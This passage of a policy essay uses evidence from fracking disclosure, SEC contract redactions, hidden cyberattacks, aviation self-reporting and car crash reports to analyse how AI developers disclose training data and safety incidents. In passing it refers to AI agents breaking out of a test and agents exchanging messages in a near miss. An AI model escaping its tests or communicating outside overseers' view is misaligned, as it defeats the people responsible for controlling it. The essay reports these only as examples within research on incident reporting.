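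None of these studies measured how much profit the copied companies lost, and the losses may have been small. Gas sells at a market price, so a driller whose neighbour gets 29% more gas does not lose customers. The leaders may have cut back on experiments for another reason, such as waiting to copy other companies' experiments. AI developers compete for the same customers, so being copied could hurt them much more.

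A fracking recipe resembles a training method or a data mixture because it tells a rival how to make the product, and the rival can judge how well it works from results that are already public. It has little in common with a safety test result. If Pennsylvania had required drillers to publish only whether their fluid had reached anyone's drinking water, competitors would have learned almost nothing about how to drill. The study therefore supports keeping training methods secret, but not withholding test results on competitive grounds.

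The comparison with training methods is also imperfect. A driller can buy the chemicals a rival uses and try them on its next well, but a developer that reads about a training method still needs the computing power and engineers to use it. Drillers also had many chances to copy because they worked on thousands of wells.

Fetter and colleagues found that the link between copying and output was strongest when they looked only at rivals' wells from the previous 180 days, and weaker when they included wells up to 720 days old, so older recipes were worth less. If training methods age at a similar rate, delaying disclosure by a year or two would remove much of the competitive cost of publishing them.

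The law also had benefits. In separate work, Fetter found that similar disclosure laws led drillers to use fewer toxic chemicals, as the public had wanted.

### How much the drillers withheld

Pennsylvania's drillers copied each other even though the law let them withhold any ingredient they considered a trade secret. Most drillers across the country have used such exemptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined more than 39,000 early FracFocus forms and found that companies had withheld about a tenth of the chemicals overall and at least one on 70% of the forms, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*.

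The share of chemicals that companies withheld then rose. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu of Harvard reviewed more than 96,000 forms and found that it was 16.5% between 2012 and April 2015. Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds* reports that Konschnik had expected the share to fall, because by then more companies were legally required to file. It may have risen partly because the companies that volunteered early had the least to hide, and the law brought in the reluctant ones. Konschnik thought companies would not make the effort unless regulators seemed to take the forms seriously.

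*Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of fracking disclosure forms with at least one trade-secret claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. The weight of the withheld material rose from 728 million pounds to 2.96 billion, partly because each job used more fluid and partly because companies began claiming secrecy for the grains, often sand, that hold the cracks open. Companies largely decide for themselves what counts as a secret, with little or no state oversight.

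These percentages overstate the secrecy in one respect, because a form that omits just one chemical out of 30 counts as withholding. They also don't measure how many of the claims were genuine.

In 2016, FracFocus changed its default form for reporting drilling chemicals. The traditional form lists each product a driller used with its ingredients underneath, which reveals the formula to rivals. The new default lists products and chemicals separately, without showing which chemicals are in which product. Residents can still see what went into the ground, but competitors can't easily work out the recipe. If drillers withheld chemicals mainly to protect recipes, this form should have made them much more open.

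Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, compared the two across 108,137 forms.

| Period | Traditional forms with something withheld | Separate-list forms with something withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2016 change | 91% | 56% |
| July to September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October to December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

The early difference came mostly from which companies used the new form. Only about 1% of forms filed before 2016 were the new version, and the companies that chose it were probably more willing to disclose anyway. The difference disappeared within about two years once other companies began using the form. The form may have helped a little. Among companies new to it, the 33 that switched completely went from withholding on 92% of their forms to 78%, while the 50 that never switched went from 98% to 95%.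 The form might explain the difference of about 11 percentage points between those declines, but companies chose whether to switch.

Drillers withheld the names of chemicals only partly to protect their recipes from rivals. They may also have feared lawsuits, since a list of chemicals helps a landowner trace polluted water back to a well. Some didn't know what they were using. In *House Bill 22-1348* (2022), the Colorado General Assembly blamed poor reporting on trade-secret claims and on drillers' and suppliers' lack of knowledge about particular chemicals. Many companies probably kept claiming secrecy because nobody stopped them.

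California did stop drillers from withholding chemicals. From 2016 it required them to disclose every chemical to the state, even those they claimed as trade secrets, and it accepted only the separate lists. Trickey and colleagues found nothing withheld on any of the 370 forms from California, although Underhill and colleagues note that companies there can still obtain trade-secret status. Neither group measured what the rule cost drillers. The California sample is also small, and drillers who objected to the rule could work elsewhere.

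Colorado's 2022 law extended the disclosure duty to manufacturers and had the state separate the chemicals from the product names. More than 60% of the wells fracked since July 2023 lacked the required filings when the Guardian checked about 18 months later, according to The Daily Climate's *Fracking operators in Colorado dodge chemical disclosure rules despite legal mandate*. Many companies did not file until the summer of 2025. Pagosa Daily Post's *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part One* quotes researcher Gary Allison, who took the longer lists of chemicals as a sign that the law was starting to work.

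An AI developer could similarly list all its datasets without saying how much of each it used or for which model. A rival would then struggle to reconstruct the data mixture. But most fracking chemicals are ordinary industrial products, whereas the name of an obscure dataset can help a rival by itself. Such a list would also do nothing to prevent copyright suits.

### Redacted contracts

Listed American companies have to file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can black out details that would help competitors, as long as those details don't matter to investors. Until 2019 they had to ask the SEC first.

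Redacting contracts also has a cost in the stock market. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that investors traded a firm's shares less when it redacted. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, widens when dealers fear that the person they're trading with knows more than they do. The part of the spread that reflects this fear was also larger when firms redacted.

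A company that redacts despite this presumably expects to lose more by publishing. Firms in competitive industries redacted more, which fits both a fear of rivals and Verrecchia's theoretical cost-threshold model. Firms issuing long-term debt, which had a particular need for investors' trust, were less likely to redact. But firms making losses also redacted more, possibly because they had bad news to hide.

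Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su tried to separate the two motives by looking at short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them in the hope that the price will fall. According to *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they accounted for the ordinary reasons for short selling and treated unusually heavy levels as a sign that a company's managers knew of bad news. Such companies asked to redact more often in the following quarter. Redactions made at those times preceded poor results, while those made when short selling was light preceded good results, as one would expect of a company protecting something valuable.

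This measure is indirect, since short sellers can be wrong, but it is some of the best evidence that companies use the same trade-secret claim for two quite different purposes. Tesla, one of the examples that prompted the study, filed an unusual number of requests during two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. Those requests let it make almost 3,000 redactions.

In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to get approval before redacting contracts in their filings. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that companies then redacted more often, and that insider trading connected with redacted contracts became more pronounced. The paper concluded that at least some of the redacted information mattered to investors, and the rules do not allow companies to redact such information.

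Under California's SB 53, developers redact their own safety documents and justify the redactions themselves, which is closer to the SEC's system after 2019 than before it. If developers behave like listed companies, some of the redactions will hide bad news. However, thousands of investors with money at stake read SEC filings, and when a redaction makes them suspicious, their trading quickly reflects it. A redacted safety framework has far fewer readers, and most of them can't penalize the developer for an omission.

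Companies that redact contracts can also reduce investors' suspicion by disclosing other news about the business. *Does Voluntary Non-Earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?*, a study summarised by the Kenan Institute (2023), found that firms that redacted contracts published more voluntary news. The business news they filed with the SEC reduced investors' uncertainty, but their voluntary statements about earnings did not.

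### When trade secrets got stronger protection

Courts in some American states accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine. It lets a company stop an employee who knows its trade secrets from joining a rival, on the grounds that the employee couldn't help using them. State courts adopted the doctrine at different times, so researchers can compare companies in states that had just adopted it with companies elsewhere.

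Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade secrets law and corporate disclosure*, found that companies named fewer of their customers after their state adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets courts stop employees who know trade secrets from joining a rival. The effect was stronger in industries that new competitors could easily enter and for companies that relied less on outside finance. Kim, Su and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, also found that companies disclosed less about customers and products.

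Better legal protection made companies more guarded, probably because rivals had been learning the information in these disclosures by hiring people. Once they couldn't, published information became more useful to them, and publishing it cost companies more. The studies measured what companies did, not how much money they saved by doing it, so they show that competitive cost affects disclosure but not how large that cost is.

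The AI disclosure most similar to naming a customer is naming a company that licenses data to a developer. A competitor that learns either name can make that company an offer. A customer may then leave altogether, while a data owner can usually license to both developers, so the first developer loses its exclusivity but keeps the data.

The result also suggests that the competitive cost of disclosure depends on where a developer is located. California's courts reject the doctrine, and many of the largest AI developers are based there. If their researchers can already take what they know to a competitor, publishing it gives away less than it would in a state where researchers can't. Developers rarely mention this when they explain their need for secrecy.

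### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Investors usually can't tell that a company has been hacked unless the company or someone else reveals it. The SEC told listed companies to disclose attacks that did material damage, but managers had a lot of discretion in deciding what was material.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. A company's shares fell by about 0.7% when it disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered one it had withheld. For a company worth $10 billion, those are losses of $70 million and $360 million.

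Amir and colleagues read the gap mainly as evidence that managers disclosed the milder attacks and hid the worse ones. A severe attack would have hurt the share price even if the company had announced it promptly. Some of the gap may still be a penalty for concealment.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the whole gap was a penalty, so that the same attack would cost 0.7% if disclosed and 3.6% if someone else found it. Hiding it would still pay on average if the chance of discovery was below about 19%:

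0.7 ÷ 3.6 = 0.19

If part of the gap reflects severity, as the researchers think, hiding an attack is worthwhile even at higher chances of discovery. The data also exclude attacks that nobody discovered. Those cost the companies nothing in the stock market, so the study can't show that concealment is usually a mistake.

An AI developer whose agents break out of a test is in a similar position. The cyberattack study makes it reasonable to suspect that incidents a developer leaves out, such as the dozens that California alleges OpenAI did not publish, are worse than those it reports. Some of the omitted incidents may have been trivial, though.

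The main difference is that a hacked company is at least partly a victim, while a developer whose own agents attack someone is the source of the harm. The developer may also face legal costs that a fall in the share price would not capture, so the 0.7% probably understates the cost of reporting such an incident.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

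The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and keep no record of it. They remove other identifying details before adding a report to the public database, and alert the FAA or others if a hazard looks urgent.

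The FAA may not use the report in a case against the reporter unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the same violation another way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. To avoid these penalties, the reporter must have filed within 10 days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years.

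The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million since it began. Nobody can say how many there would have been without the protections, because there is no comparison group. The volume also overstates candour to some extent, since a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake can file a report as insurance. The system is meant to create this incentive by giving pilots a small legal benefit for admitting mistakes, which previously exposed them to a large legal risk.

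The AI equivalent would be a near miss inside a developer, such as when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026. AI lacks several things that make the aviation system work. Anonymity is easy to preserve among hundreds of thousands of pilots but very hard among a handful of frontier developers, where a description of the model might identify the company. The waiver also covers only FAA penalties. It would not have helped OpenAI against a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, and it doesn't protect employees from being fired. Proposals to copy the aviation protections for AI would have to address these problems.

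### Crashes that companies had to report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covered driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises, and automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which need no human driver. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, and they had to report the most serious crashes within a day.

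NHTSA published the first figures in June 2022, covering about ten months. They included 392 crashes with driver assistance, of which Tesla had reported 273, and 130 with automated driving, of which Waymo had reported 62. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to rank companies. The figures did not account for how many cars each company had on the road or how far those cars drove. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers might learn of a crash only when a customer complained.

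So the company with better monitoring looked worse. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that monitors all its agents closely would have more incidents to report than one that hardly monitors them, unless the rule also required a minimum level of monitoring.

The order let companies ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Through 2025, Tesla routinely had its written accounts withheld, while Waymo generally left its own public. NHTSA's public data showed that a Tesla had hit something, and where and when, but not Tesla's description of how it happened.

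Waymo, a direct competitor of Tesla, publishes hundreds of crash descriptions, so it would be hard to argue that such descriptions are inherently trade secrets. Tesla's driver-assistance system differs from Waymo's robotaxis, but Tesla also withheld descriptions of crashes involving the robotaxis it launched in Austin in June 2025.

The difference between the companies probably has more to do with what the accounts would say and who would use them. Many of Waymo's describe a human driver rear-ending a stationary robotaxi, which supports Waymo's claim to be safer than people. Tesla has more reason to fear that lawyers would use its accounts. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver had been using Autopilot.

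In 2022 Waymo sued to stop California from releasing details of how the company handles emergencies and analyses collisions, and won. It was willing to publish what happened in a crash but not its methods, the same distinction that the drilling evidence suggests. An AI developer following this approach would publish what an agent did but withhold the design of the monitoring system that caught it.

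NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they must report minor automated-driving crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. These changes reduced the work of reporting, but Tesla continued to redact its reports.

Crash reports are the closest parallel in these industries to AI incident reports, but crashes are easier to define. They are also harder to hide, because there is usually a police report, an insurance claim or a witness.

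Companies can leave facts out of incident reports even when there were witnesses. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, in part because the state said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than these payments, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

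## Whether cheap disclosures displace costly ones

Cruise filed its crash reports but left out the most important fact. AI developers could do something similar on a larger scale by publishing so many system cards, usage policies and safety frameworks that nobody presses them for their data sources or a full list of incidents. This would be crowding out, where one disclosure makes a developer less likely to make another, readers less likely to ask for it, or a government less likely to require it.

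If a developer publishes a system card and hides its data sources, the card hasn't necessarily displaced disclosure of the sources, because the developer might have hidden them anyway. Showing displacement requires establishing what the developer would have disclosed without the card, which is much harder than listing what it left out.

### Staff time, readers and politics

Within a company, disclosures compete for limited staff time. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker takes time away from the others, as when a teacher paid by test scores stops teaching anything the tests leave out. A documentation team faces a similar choice when an index or a law gives credit for a usage policy but none for searching the training data for test questions.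 If the team has 60 working days before a launch and needs 50 for the credited documents, it has ten left for the search.

In the same model, rewarding the measured task can instead raise effort on both tasks if doing one makes the other easier. To learn which case applies, researchers would need a developer's records of who worked on what before and after a new documentation requirement, and developers don't publish those.

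Staff time can explain only some of the gaps in disclosure. Searching trillions of tokens for test questions is laborious, but naming a data supplier takes a minute, so a company that leaves the name out has chosen to. AI can also draft routine documents, as it probably did for Anthropic's training-data summary in California. That frees staff for harder work if the company wants it done.

Readers' attention is also limited, so a long document may tire them out before they notice what is missing. It may also reassure people who would otherwise have asked a question. Showing this would require giving similar readers different amounts of documentation and checking whether those with more of it overlook more omissions. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, people guessing a number were too trusting when another player chose not to reveal it, but the experiment didn't vary how much else that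 player disclosed. Nobody seems to have run a test that does this with system cards.

Voluntary steps may persuade voters and officials that an industry is handling its own problems. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models firms, activists and a regulator, and finds that firms facing an active regulator restrain themselves to pre-empt public rules. According to the abstract, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Displacing a public rule can therefore be good for society if the voluntary version is cheaper and the firms mean it. If voluntary steps do persuade people in this way, support for a strict rule should drop when people hear about a mild voluntary one. Researchers have tested this in several experiments on environmental policy.

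### Experiments on support for stricter rules

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) respond to voluntary programmes in which firms limit their own environmental harm. Relatively modest programmes made all three less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explained that firms use such programmes to signal that they are already solving the problem and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

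The result for officials matters most here, since few voters will have a view on whether developers should name their datasets. The condition that the whole industry joins is only partly met in AI. The leading American developers have safety frameworks, but several companies that promised one under the Seoul commitments have been late to publish it.

In six other experiments, the strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the mild one was a nudge that enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only the tax or decided on it first, while others could also choose the nudge or decided on the nudge first.

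| People in the experiment | Support for the tax, alone or asked first | Support for the tax with the nudge available or asked first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 800, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| 800, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| 802, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| 1,208 | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 757 | 70% | 60% |

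The totals include people in other arms of each experiment, and the 800-person experiment split one sample in half between the two descriptions of the tax. Chance could explain any one of the three smallest gaps, but all seven are in the same direction, and the pooled effect was 0.30 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced public policy.

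Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% when the nudge concerned pensions instead of energy, so participants weren't simply reluctant to support two policies at once. The mild energy nudge displaced support for the stricter tax, but asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

In the last experiment, two kinds of information removed the effect. When the researchers told people that the nudge would do little and that most emissions came from other sources, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who heard only about the nudge. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout. People seem to have overestimated how much the nudge would do, and were willing to support both policies once corrected.

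The survey choices were hypothetical, and legislators also hear from lobbyists, opponents and constituents. The AI record is mixed. New York kept the duty to publish a framework and dropped the audit, which looks like displacement, although heavy industry influence could explain it on its own. Illinois enacted an audit requirement after several developers had been publishing frameworks for years. The frameworks didn't stop three states from legislating, but they may have affected what the states required, since the leading developers were already publishing much of what California's SB 53 mandates.

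### What environmental reports leave out

Field studies can't randomise what companies publish, but they can measure whether companies publish the harmless parts. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, did this for 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They bought data from Trucost, a firm that estimates which pollutants and resources matter for each company and how much environmental damage each one does. Their measure is:

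selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of the company's total damage those indicators cover

In one example, a railway publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of the damage it does, so it scores 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published only its few worst pollutants would score below zero.

Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental performance scored about 0.10 lower on the selectivity measure, nearly half a standard deviation. This conflicts with the simple theory that firms hide bad news. Marquis and Toffel attribute it to scrutiny, because a heavy polluter expects activists to check its report and fears being caught. The difference between heavy and light polluters was larger in countries with more environmental groups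 per head and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Neither feature had a detectable effect on companies in general, so activists seem to have influenced mainly the companies with serious damage to hide.

Despite the paper's subtitle, *A Global Study of Greenwashing*, the averages also show that greenwashing wasn't the norm on this measure, although some companies did it. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange averaged −0.106 and the rest averaged −0.051. Scores below zero mean that, on average, companies disclosed a slightly larger share of their damage than of their indicators. A cement maker that reports only its greenhouse gases would also score below zero.

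The findings are correlations, and they describe what companies omitted, not whether the harmless figures displaced the harmful ones. The measure would still be useful for AI, because the transparency index gives a list of data sources the same one point as terms of use. Suppose a developer publishes ten easy items and withholds five about its data, and each data item is four times as important. It has published 67% of the items but only 33% by importance, which gives a selectivity score of 0.33. Weights like the four used here would be hard to set, because Trucost could take its weights from research on the cost of pollution and AI disclosure has nothing comparable.

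### AI warnings in annual reports

American listed companies must describe their most significant risks each year in a filing called a 10-K. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that listed AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk but did not mention it in the description of their business.

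They then read the AI passages from 50 companies closely, including the ten largest American technology firms. Vague language was common in every group. Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", which investors would already have expected. The big technology firms tended to blame societal harm on other people's misuse or faulty data, and seldom on their own systems. None of the 50 mentioned job losses or environmental harm from AI, or dangerous capabilities.

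This is partly because the form covers risks to the company and its investors, so Google could publish a safety framework about dangerous capabilities in 2024 and still leave those capabilities out of its parent company's filing. Some companies were more specific. For example, the investment firm Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies admitted that neither it nor the companies it invests in could "fully validate" how AI systems turn inputs into outputs.

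A general warning is nearly free. The company admits no particular fault by giving one, and can point to it if a shareholder later complains that nobody mentioned the risk. Readers learn very little from it, because almost any company could give the same warning, so it doesn't help investors tell careful companies from careless ones.

But this is poor evidence that the new warnings crowded out more detailed disclosures, because nearly all these companies said nothing about AI risk in 2020. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also didn't systematically count how many of the warnings were boilerplate. In the similar case of cybersecurity, companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance on it, and researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures got better.

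### What AI developers added and withdrew

If cheap disclosures displace costly ones, we should find at least one AI developer that began publishing cheap documents and then stopped publishing costly facts. Several cases nearly fit this pattern.

| Developer | What it added | What it withdrew or withheld | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A system card for GPT-4 (March 2023) | The model size, datasets and compute it had given for GPT-3 | Both at once |
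| Meta | A promise to publish a safety framework (May 2024) | The names of its book datasets (July 2023) | The withdrawal |
| xAI | A safety framework (December 2025) | The names of its datasets | Both within days |
| Anthropic | A separate framework for SB 53 | Nothing obvious; it later gave a compute ceiling and a loss curve | Not applicable |

OpenAI's case fits crowding out best. With GPT-4, it began describing its safety work at length and stopped describing how it built the model. But the company attributed the omissions to competition and safety, and nothing suggests that it would have published the datasets if it had skipped the system card. Meta's timeline doesn't fit the theory, because it stopped naming the book collections it trained on ten months before it promised a safety framework. Lawsuits explain that change far better. xAI was responding to two California laws at once,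 and fought the one it thought would hurt its business.

Google publishes model cards, yet Wan and colleagues gave it no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and architecture. Five other companies also got none. Wan and colleagues conclude that common documentation formats are inadequate. A buyer who assumed that a model card must cover the basics would be wrong, and could be falsely reassured.

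The index can't show what changed after SB 53, because its researchers finished scoring before the law took effect. Later evidence is mixed. Eight months into the new laws, the open models that Mozilla checked still lacked an adequate account of their training data. In November and December, OpenAI and Anthropic published information about pretraining loss, and Anthropic also published its ceiling on compute. Both companies had already published plenty of frameworks and system cards, which did not prevent them from releasing some sensitive information once they had a reason to.

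### The case that cheap disclosure helps

A company that has never published anything about its models has no staff, format or legal approval process for doing so. Once it has those, the next disclosure takes less work. This effect is called crowding in, and the 2024 transparency index is the best evidence of it in AI.

That year the index's researchers asked companies to fill in a standard report. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues in the 2025 edition. Roughly half the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned came from facts they had not published before. Companies also set up internal processes for answering. The form covered everything at once, and it drew out some costly disclosures along with nearly free ones. A statement that the company used no human labour to create training data, for example, was nearly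 free. But several companies also revealed for the first time the amount of compute and the hardware behind their main models, which are among the facts that developers guard most closely.

The 2025 scores also fit this account. Six companies earned at least 80% of the points for their acceptable use policies, which are among the easiest things to disclose. Those six averaged 54% on how they acquire training data, while the other seven averaged 11%. Leaving out IBM, which got full marks on data, lowers the first figure only to 45%. The companies with the fullest usage policies therefore said much more about data, when they should have said less if the policies were a substitute. A company that cares about transparency will do better on both, so this doesn't prove that one led to the other, but it does make a strong displacement effect less plausible.

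Environmental reporting offers a parallel. Companies listed on foreign stock exchanges usually face stricter rules on financial disclosure. They were also less selective in reporting their pollution, even though those rules didn't cover it. Marquis and Toffel think the habit of fuller reporting spread from finance to pollution, but companies that choose a foreign listing may have been more open to begin with.

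Cheap disclosures also give outsiders something to check developers against. Bonta could compare OpenAI's assurances about testing with its account of what went wrong, and Illinois's auditors will need a framework before they can check whether a company follows it. Even a vague promise, though weak on its own, can be the basis for a much more demanding question. Voluntary frameworks also gave legislators an existing type of document to require, so they didn't have to invent one.

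Companies don't always keep up the habit of disclosure. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute after 2024. Only seven of the 14 companies that sent a report in 2024 sent another in 2025, and no company sent its first report that year. Having built the staff and the format evidently wasn't enough to keep the other seven reporting, or to keep AI21 Labs disclosing its compute. These procedures make disclosures easier to prepare, but they don't make the information less useful to rivals.

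### Rising commercial value could produce the same pattern

A company can add cheap disclosures and drop costly ones without either decision affecting the other. Growth alone could do it.

Suppose a developer gains trust worth $5 million by naming its data sources, but loses 2% of its revenue to rivals as a result. Suppose also that a system card costs $1 million to prepare and brings in customers worth 0.5% of revenue.

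| Annual revenue | Net gain from naming data sources | Net gain from a system card | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3 million | −$0.5 million | Data sources only |
| $1 billion | −$15 million | $4 million | System card only |

As its revenue grows tenfold, the company starts publishing a system card and stops publishing its list of sources. It would withhold the list even if system cards were banned, because publishing it would still lose the company $15 million. So an outsider would be wrong to suspect, however naturally, that the card replaced the list. The legal risk of publishing the list also grows with revenue, with or without a system card, because a richer company is a better target for a copyright suit.

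Some evidence supports this explanation. Wan and colleagues blame copyright litigation and competition for secrecy about data and compute, and these pressures are unrelated to how many policies a company publishes. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The explanation would predict this openness, because a public body of that kind has much less to lose commercially, but one consortium is a very small sample.

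Secrecy could also lead developers to make more of the easy disclosures. American firms that redact their contracts publish more voluntary news about their business, probably to calm investors who have noticed the missing information. A developer that has already decided to hide its data might likewise publish a longer system card to look open. In that case, discouraging longer cards would leave the public with less information and no new facts about the data.

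### A test that could tell them apart

New laws don't provide a clean test of whether cheap disclosures displace costly ones. SB 53 mainly covers the largest developers, so any difference between their disclosures and those of smaller companies could come from revenue rather than the law. Most of the companies it covers were also publishing safety frameworks before they had to, so the law changed their cheap disclosures too little to show the effect of adding more.

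Researchers could instead run a randomized experiment with 60 developers, including small ones and companies that fine-tune other people's models. A randomly chosen half would get free help in preparing cheap disclosures (a model card, a usage policy and a list of risks) and public credit for publishing them. Six months later, the researchers would ask all 60 for the same ten costly disclosures, such as their five largest data sources, the compute used in the final training run and the number of serious incidents in the past year. Because the help is assigned at random, commercial value should be about the same in the two groups.

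| If this explanation is right | The helped group's answers to the costly questions |
|---|---|
| Crowding out | Fewer than the other group's |
| Crowding in | More than the other group's |
| Only commercial value matters | About as many, with high earners in both groups answering less |

The help has to stop before the companies receive the costly questions. Otherwise the assistants might answer those too, and the result would show only that companies accept free help.

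With 30 developers in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 24 percentage points, because companies' scores on data acquisition vary widely (their standard deviation in the 2025 index was about 33 points). Detecting a gap of ten points would take around 170 developers in each group, far more than exist at the frontier. Scoring every company beforehand and comparing changes would help somewhat. Even so, if the two groups gave similar answers, that would rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

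The political mechanism is much easier to test, because there are thousands of legislators, aides and officials to ask. Researchers could tell one group that the leading developers all publish safety frameworks, give a second group the same information with a short account of what the frameworks leave out, and tell a third group nothing about them. They would then ask all three groups whether the law should require independent audits and named data sources. If the carbon tax results carry over, support should be lower in the group told only that the frameworks exist than in the other two.

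## How policy could reach the costly disclosures

California required developers to describe their training data but got summaries that named no sources. Companies are more likely to disclose information they guard if a law reduces the specific risk that makes them guard it. For example, a confidential filing keeps a training method from rivals but does little for a developer that fears the attorney general, who may be able to read the filing.

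### Keeping information from rivals

California's SB 53 already uses confidential filing for the quarterly summaries that large developers send the state about catastrophic risk from their internal models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, so neither rivals nor the public learn anything from them.

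Delayed publication suits information that loses its value quickly, such as which model family an internal model belongs to, and regulators can see it in the meantime. For compute, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing aggregate figures. A developer might say that the share of its compute used by internal models had risen by half in a year, without giving the share itself. Even that could push competitors to speed up their own internal research, so Charnock and colleagues would have developers send the figures most likely to intensify the race to regulators, or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements, instead of publishing them.

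A rule that binds all rivals also reduces the competitive cost of disclosure, because each company learns from the others' disclosures. Suppose publishing a method costs a company $10 million in lost advantage, and reading a rival's is worth $6 million. If both must publish, the company's net loss falls to $4 million. A leader that gains only $2 million from reading a weaker rival's method still loses $8 million, so the best developers will resist such a rule most. Developers the rule doesn't cover can read everything the others publish without publishing anything themselves.

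### Limiting what a report can cost in court

None of these tools helps much with lawsuits, but a legislature can limit how courts and regulators use a report. For example, under a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody may use a company's report, or any document the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in a lawsuit. Regulators generally can't punish a company based on information they obtained only from the report. The underlying records, such as server logs, remain open to discovery.

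SB 53 gives AI developers much less protection. Its public-records exemption stops journalists and rivals from requesting an incident report, but the attorney general can still receive it. The law does excuse a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Protecting incident reports may shield wrongdoing. A developer that ignored warnings for weeks could file a report the day before a newspaper published the story, then claim immunity. A law could limit this by protecting only reports filed within a few days of discovery and excluding deliberate conduct and false reports, much as the aviation scheme does. People harmed by the incident could still sue using the logs, but they couldn't use the report to work out which logs to ask for, so even a narrow protection makes some valid claims harder to win.

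How much protection would persuade a developer to report? Suppose an incident would cost $10 million in court if the developer reported it, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it otherwise. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report a qualifying incident is $1 million. Hiding the incident therefore has an expected cost of:

0.1 × ($10 million + $1 million) = $1.1 million

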